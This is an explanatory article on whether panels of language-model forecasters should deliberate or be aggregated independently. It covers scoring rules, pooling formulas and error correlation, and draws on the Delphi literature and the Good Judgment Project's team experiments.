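# Should AI forecasters deliberate together or be aggregated independently?

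## What are the two ways of combining forecasts, and how is the result judged?

Forecast aggregation combines several estimates of the same future event into one. A weather service might combine the results of several storm models, and a ministry might combine a dozen analysts' estimates of how likely a war is. Researchers now do this with panels of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two ways. In independent aggregation, each model answers without seeing the others' answers, and a formula, usually some kind of average, combines them. In deliberation, the models see each other's estimates or reasons and answer again, and the formula combines the new answers.

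### One question, two routes

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, put 202 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus to three models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One question was whether initial jobless claims in the United States (new filings for unemployment insurance) would exceed 220,000 in the week ending 21 June 2025. The background notes included the latest count, 247,000, which was the highest in eight months, and news of mounting layoffs. Before giving a probability, each model had to write down how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the answer could turn out to be No or Yes.

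In independent aggregation, the models do nothing more after giving their forecasts. Suppose the three models answer 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A formula combines these into one number, which is the panel's forecast.

In deliberation, each model then receives the other two models' reasoning and forecasts, with a prompt to say which of their points it had not considered and whether it finds them convincing. The prompt also includes a note that the model need not change its forecast. Suppose the models now answer 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75, and the same formula pools these instead. The actual count was 236,000, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims Report Update* (2025), so the answer was Yes. A revision to 237,000 a week later did not change the answer.

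Real panels sometimes move much further than that. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of one model partly different documents and asked whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say the word "nervous" during a television appearance. The copies first answered 0.68, 0.72 and 0.22. The two high forecasts relied on an interview in which Carpenter had used the word, while the third copy argued that any particular word is unlikely in one short broadcast. After the copies exchanged arguments and cited documents, but not their probabilities, they answered 0.28, 0.24 and 0.23. The mean fell from 0.54 to 0.25, and Carpenter did not say the word. The same procedure made the forecasts worse when the question was whether the American football player Jaelan Phillips would change teams before the trade deadline. The forecasts fell from 0.18, 0.18 and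 0.27 to 0.12, 0.14 and 0.14, but the trade went through. No document in the collection mentioned trade talks, so the copies had no evidence of them to share.

One can find a case for either route this way. Deciding between them takes a score and a lot of questions.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. The model that forecast 0.7 for the jobless claims was 0.3 short of 1, so it scored 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 on that question. If the count had been under 220,000, the gap would have been 0.7 and the score 0.49.

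Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For the same forecast of 0.7, it is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the outcome is yes and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it is no. Again, a lower score is better.

| Forecast | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Log loss, if yes | Log loss, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
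| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The two scores differ most in the bottom right of the table. When the event doesn't happen, raising the forecast from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.17 to the Brier score but doubles the log loss. The Brier score can't exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit, and a forecaster who says 1 and is wrong gets an infinite loss. For this reason, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), which scores its panels on a logarithmic scale, clips every pooled forecast to between 0.05 and 0.95.

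Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the event has a true chance q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right is the unpredictability of the event, which no forecaster can reduce. The second is zero only when p equals q. If an event's true chance is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21. An overconfident forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25, the same as an uninformative forecast of 0.5.

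The first term also gives a baseline for judging a Brier score, which means little on its own. Li and colleagues used 250 prediction-market questions, of which 23.2 per cent ended in Yes. Forecasting 0.232 every time would have scored 0.178, and none of the nine rival single-model and multi-model methods they ran on those questions did better.

That constant forecast is also perfectly calibrated, since events given a probability of 0.232 happen 23.2 per cent of the time. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen, is therefore worth checking alongside the score but cannot replace it. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, measure it in the usual way. They sort forecasts into ten bins, compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number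 of forecasts.

### Three formulas for pooling

The mean of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 is 0.733. Every forecast pulls on it, and a forecast far from the rest pulls harder.

The median, the forecast in the middle, is 0.70. It would stay at 0.70 whether the highest forecast were 0.71 or 0.99. This protects the panel against one extreme forecast, but it also discards any useful information behind that forecast.

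The log-odds mean first converts each probability to odds: 0.6 becomes 1.5 to 1, 0.7 becomes 2.33 to 1, and 0.9 becomes 9 to 1. It then averages the logarithms of these odds (0.41, 0.85 and 2.20) to get 1.15, which converts back to odds of about 3.16 to 1, or a probability of 0.76. Some authors call this the geometric mean of the odds, because multiplying the three odds together and taking the cube root gives the same result.

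On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.9 to 0.99 is larger than the step from 0.5 to 0.9, so near-certain forecasts carry a lot of weight. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which pooling 0.001 with 0.5 produces about 0.03, while the plain mean would be 0.25. The pooled forecast is much better if the first forecaster has seen decisive evidence, but if that forecaster was merely careless, its mistake largely determines the result.

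The choice of aggregation formula can matter in practice. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) opens with a governor who must decide whether to evacuate Miami when three hurricane models give a 10, 25 and 70 per cent chance of landfall. The median is 25 per cent, averaging the log-odds gives 31 per cent, and the simple average is 35 per cent.

Whether the mean or the log-odds mean is correct depends on where the forecasts came from, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works this out case by case. The mean is correct when each forecast describes a different possible situation, only one of which is real. The log-odds mean is correct when, among other cases, all the forecasters are repeating the same evidence. If the forecasters start from the same prior and each then sees separate evidence, neither is correct. Separate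 pieces of evidence add up, so one should multiply the odds. With even odds as the common starting point, forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 then combine to 31.5 to 1, or 0.97. This is the reasoning behind extremizing, which means moving a pooled forecast further from 50 per cent.

So the same three answers can justify anything from 0.70 to 0.97, depending on how much the three models' evidence overlaps. Forecasters can't work out the overlap from the numbers alone, but they might from the written reasons, which is one serious argument for letting them exchange those reasons.

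### Why averaging works, and what correlation takes away

Suppose the best possible forecast from the available evidence is 0.7. One model misreads a report and forecasts too high, while another gives too much weight to history and forecasts too low. Averaging their forecasts partly cancels the two errors and keeps what the models got right.

An exact identity explains this for squared error, which Aitchison and colleagues trace to 1994 work on neural networks. The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the members minus their average squared distance from the mean. In the jobless-claims example, the members score 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, which averages 0.087. Their average squared distance from the mean of 0.733 is 0.016. The mean scores 0.071, which is the difference between 0.087 and 0.016.

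Because the spread is never negative, the mean never does worse than the average member, whatever the panel or question. A study that reports only that its panel beat the average member is therefore reporting a result of algebra. Beating the best member is a real achievement and less common. Among 1,121 pairs of AI forecasters that Peng and colleagues examined, the simple mean scored better than both members in 66 per cent. The record is poorer for human professionals predicting economic quantities. In *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), an analysis of a long-running survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, the average beat every individual in fewer than 2 per cent of forecasts.

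*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) warns that the identity does not mean more disagreement makes a panel more accurate. Adding spread also changes the members' errors, and in the Philadelphia data wider spread was associated with larger errors in the average forecast. Spread helps when it comes from members erring in different directions.

Error correlation, written r, measures how far that is the case. It is 0 when one forecaster's error gives no hint of another's and 1 when all of them always err together. Let n forecasters have errors of the same variance (the typical squared size of the error, leaving aside any constant lean), and let every pair have the same correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². As a share of one forecaster's error variance, that comes to

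r + (1 − r)/n.

Adding forecasters shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, converts the same formula into an effective number of independent judges, n/[1 + (n − 1)r], which is easier to picture.

| Forecasters averaged | Variance left, r = 0 | Variance left, r = 0.6 | Effective number, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 1.4 |
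| 10 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| very many | 0 | 0.60 | 1.7 |

Averaging ten forecasters whose errors are uncorrelated removes nine tenths of the error variance. If their errors correlate at 0.6, ten forecasters do about as well as one and a half independent ones, and the ten-thousandth adds almost nothing. In Arbuzov's example, twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. The formula does not cover a bias that all members share in full, such as overestimating the chance of dramatic events, and averaging does not reduce it.

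Language models are likely to make similar errors because they train on much of the same text and may read the same search results. Three copies of one model differ only in the random sampling that generates their answers. The value of r for actual models has to be measured, and 0.6 is only an illustration here. Part of r comes from the unpredictability of events rather than from similarities between the models. If three excellent forecasters all give an event a probability of 0.7 and it does not happen, they are all wrong in the same direction, and no choice of panel could have prevented it.

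### The fair comparison

Discussion can make each member more accurate, by sharing a fact or exposing a misreading, but it can also make the members' errors more alike, which hurts the pooled forecast. Suppose discussion raises the correlation between three forecasters' errors from 0.3 to 0.9. By the formula, each member's error variance must fall by 43 per cent for the pooled forecast to stay as good as it was. If it falls by only 40 per cent, the pooled forecast gets worse even though every member has improved a great deal.

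Discussion should therefore be judged by comparing the group's pooled forecast after discussion with the same members' pooled forecast before it. Beating a single member shows little, since pooling without discussion would usually do that too. Schneider and Schramm made this comparison question by question, using the median of the three first-round forecasts and the median of the three second-round forecasts.

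The pooling formula must also be the same for both methods and chosen in advance. The invented jobless claims example shows why. In the second round, the models' forecasts only moved closer together, and their mean stayed the same.

| | Before exchange | After exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.72, 0.73, 0.75 |
| Average Brier score of the members | 0.087 | 0.071 |
| Brier score of the mean | 0.071 | 0.071 |
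| Brier score of the median | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| Brier score of the log-odds mean | 0.058 | 0.071 |

The average member scores better after the exchange. The mean forecast is unchanged, the median is better and the log-odds mean is worse, all calculated from the same six numbers. A researcher who picked the formula after seeing the results could report a gain, a loss or no effect.

The choice of baseline makes a similar difference in real data. On the 250 questions of Li and colleagues, one copy of the model reasoning alone over all the documents had a Brier score of 0.206. A panel of three copies, each of which had read its own share of the documents, scored 0.165 after exchanging arguments. The same kind of panel scored 0.170 without the exchange. The exchange accounts for 0.005 of the 0.042 improvement, and when Li and colleagues resampled the questions to see how much that 0.005 might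 vary by chance, they could not distinguish it from zero.

Discussion also takes more computation. Three models answering twice make six calls per question, where three independent forecasts need three, and the later calls are longer because each model must read what the others wrote. A fair comparison for a discussion among three models is therefore a panel of about six independent forecasters. By the formula, going from three forecasters to six cuts the remaining variance from 0.33 to 0.17 if errors are uncorrelated, but only from 0.73 to 0.67 if r is 0.6. The larger panel is thus a stronger alternative to discussion when its members are varied than when they are near-copies. Aitchison and colleagues treat the design as a problem of allocating a fixed number of forecasts per question, and point out that another forecast from the same model adds much less than one from an equally skilled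 model that makes different errors.

Studies of AI debate have often skipped this comparison. *PACE* (2026), which tries to separate the effect of communication from that of extra computation, re-examined three earlier studies that did compare debate with repeated sampling, where one model answers many times and the answers go to a vote. Debate did better in 19, 17 and 21 per cent of the comparisons respectively. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared the two at matched budgets on 23 small models. Three agents debating for three rounds had no measurable advantage over nine independent answers on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and scored 2.3 percentage points lower on a test of common sense. These tasks have known right answers, and a model can sometimes recognise a correct solution when another model presents it. Nobody can recognise a correct forecast before the event, so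 the results do not carry over directly to forecasting. They do show that much of an apparent gain from discussion may come from asking more often.

Write-ups can also omit cost. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a small audit of benchmark papers in which none of the eight papers on AI agents reported what the agents cost to run.

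## What did Delphi studies find about anonymous rounds of feedback?

Long before language models existed, researchers compared the answers people gave independently with those they gave after an exchange. The best-known procedure for such an exchange is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. In Delphi, experts answer a question privately, receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and answer again.

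### How the procedure works

Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes RAND's first Delphi panel, in which Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after further questionnaires the range narrowed to 167 to 360. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gives the aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts. The panel did move closer to consensus, but we don't know whether its estimates became more accurate, because no such attack has happened.

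In what later became the standard procedure, a facilitator sends every expert the same questionnaire, collects the answers, and works out the median and the quartiles (the two values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the answers). Everyone receives these figures and answers again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the facilitator invites anyone whose answer lies outside the quartiles to defend or reconsider it. The median or mean of the last round becomes the group's answer, whether or not every expert agrees with it.

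Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, explains that each feature of Delphi addresses a problem with meetings. The person who talks most tends to sway the group, even though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Anonymity counters this by hiding who is speaking. Much of the talk is also what Dalkey calls "noise", which serves the interests of the speakers or the group and doesn't help solve the problem. A facilitator cuts most of it out by passing on only a summary. People in groups also give in to majorities. Delphi uses a formula to calculate the final answer, so a dissenter can keep a different number to the end and still have it counted.

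### Dalkey's experiments

In 1968 Dalkey's team paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer questions whose answers could be found in an almanac, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965 or how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The students didn't know the answers, but they could reason their way to an estimate. Each group, usually of 11 to 30 people, answered 20 questions, saw the median and quartiles of its answers, and answered again.

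Across eleven groups and 220 questions, the second median was more accurate than the first on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and unchanged on 80. When the median changed, it became more accurate 64 per cent of the time. No group got worse on more questions than it improved on.

The group's answer improved only slightly, though. Dalkey measured individual accuracy as well, and individual students improved a great deal, largely because those with wild first guesses moved towards the middle. (Answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000.) But wild guesses barely affect a median, so correcting them did little for the group.

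Some of the gain might have come from thinking about the questions again. Dalkey checked this with two groups that answered again without feedback, one after half an hour and the other after 24 hours.

| Change in the group median, 20 questions | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second answer after 24 hours, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Control group for the same questions, with feedback | 8 | 7 | 5 |
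| The 24-hour group's third answer, with feedback | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Second answer after half an hour, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| The half-hour group's third answer, with feedback | 9 | 6 | 5 |

Dalkey concluded that rethinking alone does not help and that feedback does. The first claim fits the table better than the second, because the 24-hour group gained nothing when it finally received feedback. Each row covers 20 questions, so chance could account for most of these differences.

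Two experiments compared Delphi with group discussion. In the first, two groups of five graduate students alternated between the methods. For each discussion, a randomly chosen leader had the group list everything it knew and consider several ways of reaching an estimate before agreeing on one. The Delphi median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the consensus on 7, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second, 23 people gave private estimates, saw the medians, and estimated again. They then talked in groups of two or three and gave a third private estimate. The feedback improved 8 medians and worsened 4, while the discussion that followed improved 9 and worsened 8.

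Dalkey also reports a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups did better on 13, and groups free to work however they liked did better on 2. Campbell then had the groups discuss a few of the indices face to face. Discussion made most of the Delphi groups' answers worse but most of the other groups' answers better, so talking may mainly help people who have not yet exchanged information.

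### The count across studies

Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, covered thirty years of similar experiments. According to its abstract, Delphi beat independent aggregation (which the review calls "statistical groups") in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary interacting groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two.

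The first score makes the evidence look stronger than it is, as Rowe and Wright's (2001) study-by-study review in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* shows. Only five of the 12 studies counted in Delphi's favor found a significant increase in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may be analyses of the same data. In another five, Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin that chance could explain. The remaining two found a benefit under some conditions but not others. One of these, by Jolson and Rossow, had computing staff and naval personnel estimate almanac figures. Panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on other questions.

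Many of the studies make the right comparison by setting a panel's final pooled answer against its own first-round pool, so the same people serve as their own control. One possible flaw, which Rowe and Wright point out, is that people who know others will see their answers may think harder in the first round. That would make the first round a tougher benchmark than a separate group, which is not a problem. But the comparison doesn't account for the effort the extra rounds take. In Dalkey's data, the error of a pooled answer was still falling at 29 members, so some of that effort could have gone into adding people.

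Delphi's record on probability forecasts is worse than the totals suggest. In a study by Parenté and colleagues, Delphi rounds improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would happen. Gustafson and colleagues had people estimate likelihoods, and their Delphi panels were less accurate than their own first-round averages on seven of eight items and less accurate than separate independent groups on six. Fischer compared four ways of combining probability forecasts and found no substantial difference between them. These three studies come closest to the yes-or-no questions that AI forecasters now answer, and none of them found that Delphi improved the probabilities.

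One likely reason is that feedback corrects some kinds of mistakes more easily than others. Someone who estimates that Africa has 500 telephones learns a lot from a median in the millions, but a forecaster who gives an event a 70 per cent chance and sees a median of 55 per cent learns only that others are less sure.

Panellists also need different information to exchange. In a study by Sniezek that ended in a tie, all the panellists had the same information, which Rowe and Wright say gave Delphi no basis for improvement.

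### Who moves, and who stays put

If every member moved to the median, the median would not change. Feedback can improve the pooled answer only if the right people move more than others. Dalkey explained the improvement by dividing the panel into "holdouts", who keep their first answer, and "swingers", who change it. If the holdouts are better informed, the group's average moves towards them.

The algebra is short. Let a share h of the panel hold out with an average forecast H, while the rest start from an average of S. The panel's mean is G = hH + (1 − h)S. If the swingers move a fraction λ of the way towards G, the new mean is

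G′ = G + λh(1 − h)(H − S).

The group's new mean forecast lies between its old mean and the holdouts' forecast, so it must improve whenever the holdouts are closer to the truth than the old mean was.

Suppose two forecasters hold at 0.8 and two start at 0.4, which gives a mean of 0.6. The second pair move halfway to the mean, to 0.5, and the mean rises to 0.65. If the event happens, the Brier score of the mean falls from 0.16 to 0.12. If it doesn't, the score rises from 0.36 to 0.42. The exchange raises the first pair's weight in the average of the original forecasts from 50 to 62.5 per cent. On this account, Delphi gives more weight to people who change their forecasts less, and how well it works depends on how closely their reluctance to change tracks their knowledge.

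There is some evidence that anonymous feedback moves a group towards its more accurate members. Dalkey found that panellists who kept their estimates had been more accurate in the first round than those who changed them. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that the more accurate panellists changed their estimates less, and that the group average moved towards them.

But holdouts also tend to be people whose first answer was near the median. They have little reason to move, and answers near the median are usually better than average, so part of their advantage may not come from being better informed. The account also fails to explain all of Dalkey's data. Between the rounds, the number of cases in which the whole group beat its holdouts rose from 94 to 125. That can't happen if the swingers only drift towards the average, because holdouts who start ahead of the group would then stay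 ahead. Dalkey inferred that a second, weaker force was also at work, because among people at the same distance from the median, those whose first answers were further from the truth tended to change them more. Dalkey could not say how the feedback caused this.

A rival explanation is that less confident panellists change their answers more, whether or not they know less. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer found that confident panellists changed less, but Rowe and Wright found no such link. Confidence also isn't much of a guide to knowledge. In Dalkey's groups, the correlation between accuracy and self-ratings ranged from 0.07 to 0.65, and selecting people with high self-ratings never produced a more accurate subgroup.

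### Numbers or reasons

Most laboratory Delphi studies give participants only the mean or median of the group's estimates. They see where the others stand but not why, so they have no grounds for moving toward the average. Rowe and Wright note that in studies comparing this feedback with simply asking people again, the feedback was unnecessary or even harmful.

Dalkey had also tried adding reasons to the feedback. In one experiment, members whose answers fell outside the interquartile range explained themselves, and the group read a summary before the third round. Their answers were no more accurate than those of a control group that received only the numbers. The Delphi sessions in the earlier comparison with face-to-face groups also passed on reasons, and their accuracy peaked in the second round and then declined. Dalkey cautioned that the reasons were only more opinions from students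 who didn't know the answer, and that no experiment had given groups hard information as feedback.

The 1996 experiment, published as *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (1996), gave a different result. Rowe and Wright had some panellists simply answer again, showed others the group's means and medians, and showed a third set the others' reasons without any averages. Accuracy improved most among those who read reasons. They were less inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. The other panellists made larger changes that brought them no closer to it. Rowe and Wright conclude that information moves people less than social pressure does, but to better effect. They recommend feeding back the average together with a rationale from every panellist, since people with similar forecasts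 may have quite different grounds for them. (Li and colleagues in effect used the reasons-only version with their copies of one model.)

A larger and more recent experiment is less encouraging. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about the near future. After answering, each person saw between 6 and 18 answers with reasons, collected beforehand from other people. Two thirds of these contradicted the person's own answer, yet people didn't change much more than one answer in ten in any condition. The changes improved answers about as often as they worsened them, and neither the number of answers shown nor the variety of reasons affected accuracy.

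The design explains some of this. In a real panel, a majority against you is itself evidence, because majorities are more often right than wrong. Here everyone faced a majority against them, including those who had answered correctly, so the head count carried no information. Only the quality of the reasons could help, and apparently it didn't help much. People also had to choose between yes and no, so they could not move partway towards the others, as a forecaster can by going from 0.8 to 0.7. The experiment is a better test of whether people can recognise a good argument about the future than of Delphi as a whole.

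### Is agreement a sign of accuracy?

RAND also published a harsh critique of the method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and advised against using it until its principles had been established by experiment. Sackman's main charge, which a 1975 book, *Delphi Critique*, followed, is that Delphi meets neither the professional standards for opinion questionnaires nor the scientific standards for experiments with people. Another concern is that people move toward the middle because the organisers show them where it is, and the narrower range can then be mistaken for a finding. If that is the only reason the range narrowed in the bomb study, the narrowing shows the effect of the procedure and is not evidence about bombs.

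Dalkey's data support much of this worry. In the first round, the average error rose with the spread of the answers, so a group whose members agreed closely was usually nearer the truth. After feedback, the same spread went with a larger error. The answers had converged by more than their accuracy justified, which Dalkey described as "too much convergence." Agreement among people who have not seen each other's answers is therefore useful evidence, but the same degree of agreement after an exchange is weaker evidence.

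Delphi's defenders have mostly blamed unfavorable results on how the studies were run. Rowe and Wright argue that many laboratory versions are poor examples of Delphi because they use students instead of experts, almanac questions instead of forecasts, and only medians as feedback. That's a fair criticism, but if such studies are too crude to count against Delphi, they are also too crude to supply its 12 wins. The stopping rule offers a better defense. Rowe and Wright would end the rounds when answers become stable, whether or not the panelists agree, and they call it a mistake to keep going in the hope of forcing a consensus. They suggest that three rounds are generally enough. In one study accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and in another it stopped rising after the fourth.

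Anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to agree. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that panellists still feel pulled towards a consensus, and that they may take another member's confidence as a sign of status even though it is no guide to expertise. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, expect changes of mind to be justified most often in mixed groups that protect minority opinions. Organisers can design for both conditions, whether the panellists are people or the AI models that researchers have begun to put through Delphi rounds.

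### Talking before a private second estimate

Some procedures restore discussion but still collect estimates privately. Hanea, Hemming and colleagues developed one of these, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), for expert judgement. Each expert looks into the question and gives a private first estimate. The experts then see one another's estimates and discuss the evidence and the reasons for their differences. Each gives a second estimate in private, and a formula combines these. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misreadings of the question, and no one has to negotiate a final number.

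The nominal group technique, an older, related method, also has people estimate, talk, and then estimate alone. Rowe and Wright list six studies comparing it with Delphi. Two favoured the nominal group technique, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference. Discussion thus has no clear advantage over written feedback, perhaps because it lets the most fluent speakers regain their influence. In 1968, Dalkey took 23 students through much the same steps, and nine results were better and eight worse.

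Panelists' forecasts can be pooled with equal or unequal weights. Bolger and colleagues point to work by Hanea and others in which the weights depend on measured past performance. That is a sounder basis than stubbornness or stated confidence, but it requires a record of many similar questions with known answers. Rowe and Wright doubted that human panels would often have such a record, and recommended equal weights.

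## Do human forecasters predict better in teams?

The Good Judgment Project had such a record. Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers gave it probabilities for hundreds of political and economic events, and it scored these forecasts once the outcomes were known. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, led the project. It was one of five university groups in a forecasting tournament held by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Volunteers could revise their forecasts at any time until a question closed.

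The project won the tournament and ran experiments within it, randomly assigning people to work alone or in teams. The experiments therefore tested deliberation on real forecasts over months rather than on almanac questions over an afternoon.

### What random assignment showed

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two years and 199 questions. In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to one of three conditions. Some forecast alone. Others forecast alone but saw the distribution of everyone else's forecasts, roughly as Delphi panellists do. The rest joined teams of up to 25 and could exchange news, reasons and criticism on a website.

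The project also randomly assigned some people in each group to about 45 minutes of training in probability. They learned to start from how often similar events have happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Others had training in imagining scenarios, which helped less. In the second year, the project kept only the lone forecasters and the teams, which now had at most 15 members each.

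The project's Brier scores run from 0 to 2 because it added the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no". On a yes-or-no question, they are double the scores used so far, so a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

| Average Brier score of individual forecasters | First week, untrained | Last week, untrained | First week, trained in probability | Last week, trained in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
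| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Year 1, in a team | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, in a team | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Team members did best overall in both years, and in the first year people who saw the crowd's forecasts did better than people who saw no one else's. Both differences were statistically significant. Training also helped, but less. In the last week of a question in Year 1, training lowered the scores of people working alone by 0.02, while being in a team lowered scores by 0.09 (lower is better).

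Among untrained people that year, the teams' lead was only 0.02 in a question's first week, as one would expect if teammates mostly helped by alerting each other to news. The teams' advantage remained after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for how late people forecast and how often they revised.

The size of the benefit is less certain. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) used data on 982 people from the second and third years and found that ordinary teams did only slightly better than people working alone. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers 743 participants in the first two years, and a Pharmacy Times report on it, *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*, puts the teams' lead at about 10 per cent.

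Because the assignment was random, the advantage can't come from better forecasters choosing to join teams. Dropout was 7 per cent in the first year and 3 per cent in the second, probably too little to matter much. But the experiment tested everything that came with being in a team, not just discussion. Team members also had extra instruction in explaining forecasts and criticising other people's, and their team's score appeared on a leaderboard. Everyone who answered enough questions got the same pay ($150 in the first year, $250 in the second) however accurate they were, so accuracy was rewarded only with status, and having teammates may simply have made people try harder.

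People also chose which questions to answer, and team members answered fewer. Mellers and colleagues scored people relative to others on the same question, which removes the benefit of choosing easy questions but not of choosing questions you know something about.

Teams did worse on some questions. One question, posed in September 2011, was whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The project's best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, the usual rate for such events, and gradually lowered their estimates. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a score of 1.44, worse than the 1.31 averaged by untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of 15 and 19 per cent would have earned about the same scores. Events with a 15 per cent chance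 do happen, so this doesn't prove that the teams made a mistake. A team that moves further from 50 per cent than its members would have alone scores better on most questions but worse when the unlikely outcome happens.

### What the team members did

Horowitz and colleagues studied what the teams wrote. Members talked on an online forum under usernames, with no appointed leader, and could see each other's accuracy scores on closed questions. Each member entered an individual forecast, so the team didn't have to agree on a number.

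The posts illustrate how people used each other's work. One forecaster came close to herding by copying a teammate's 55 per cent, but gave a reason to doubt it: all the articles the teammate had found were from the previous year. Another posted a rough calculation, based on how far a price usually moves in a year, that gave a 14 per cent chance of its reaching 105. This forecaster added that option prices implied about 10 per cent, and asked teammates to criticise the method.

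On about half the questions, the most active member of an ordinary team posted at least eight times as much as the average member. In the elite teams, which the project formed from its best forecasters, the most active member typically posted three to six times as much as the average. Teams in which more members commented were more accurate, but the benefit levelled off when about 40 per cent of the team took part. In the elite teams, accuracy was also higher when a post both drew on teammates' work and added original analysis.

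Mellers and colleagues found that team members who commented more were more accurate, but the correlation was only about 0.2. This doesn't show that commenting made people more accurate, since people who know more about a question probably have more to post.

### Did the pooled forecast improve?

All the scores so far are for individual forecasters. Individuals can improve a great deal while their pooled answer barely changes, as happened with Dalkey's students. For example, people who saw the crowd's forecasts could have improved just by moving towards the average.

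There is some evidence that much of the teams' advantage came from reducing noise, which averaging independent forecasts also does. Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers (2021) split gains in accuracy into more information, less bias (a general lean towards too high or too low) and less noise (scatter unrelated to the outcome). According to a summary of their results on the blog Entropic Thoughts, working in a team lowered the Brier score by 0.03 through less noise, and by 0.01 each through more information and less bias. The largest of the three gains may therefore not have required forecasters to talk to each other.

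A better test compares one set of pooled forecasts with another. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events through either a prediction market or a prediction poll. In a market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. In a poll, people state probabilities, alone or in teams, and a formula pools them. The market beat the simple mean of the polls in both seasons of the study. Team polls beat the market once the formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. Their lead was largest at the start of long questions.

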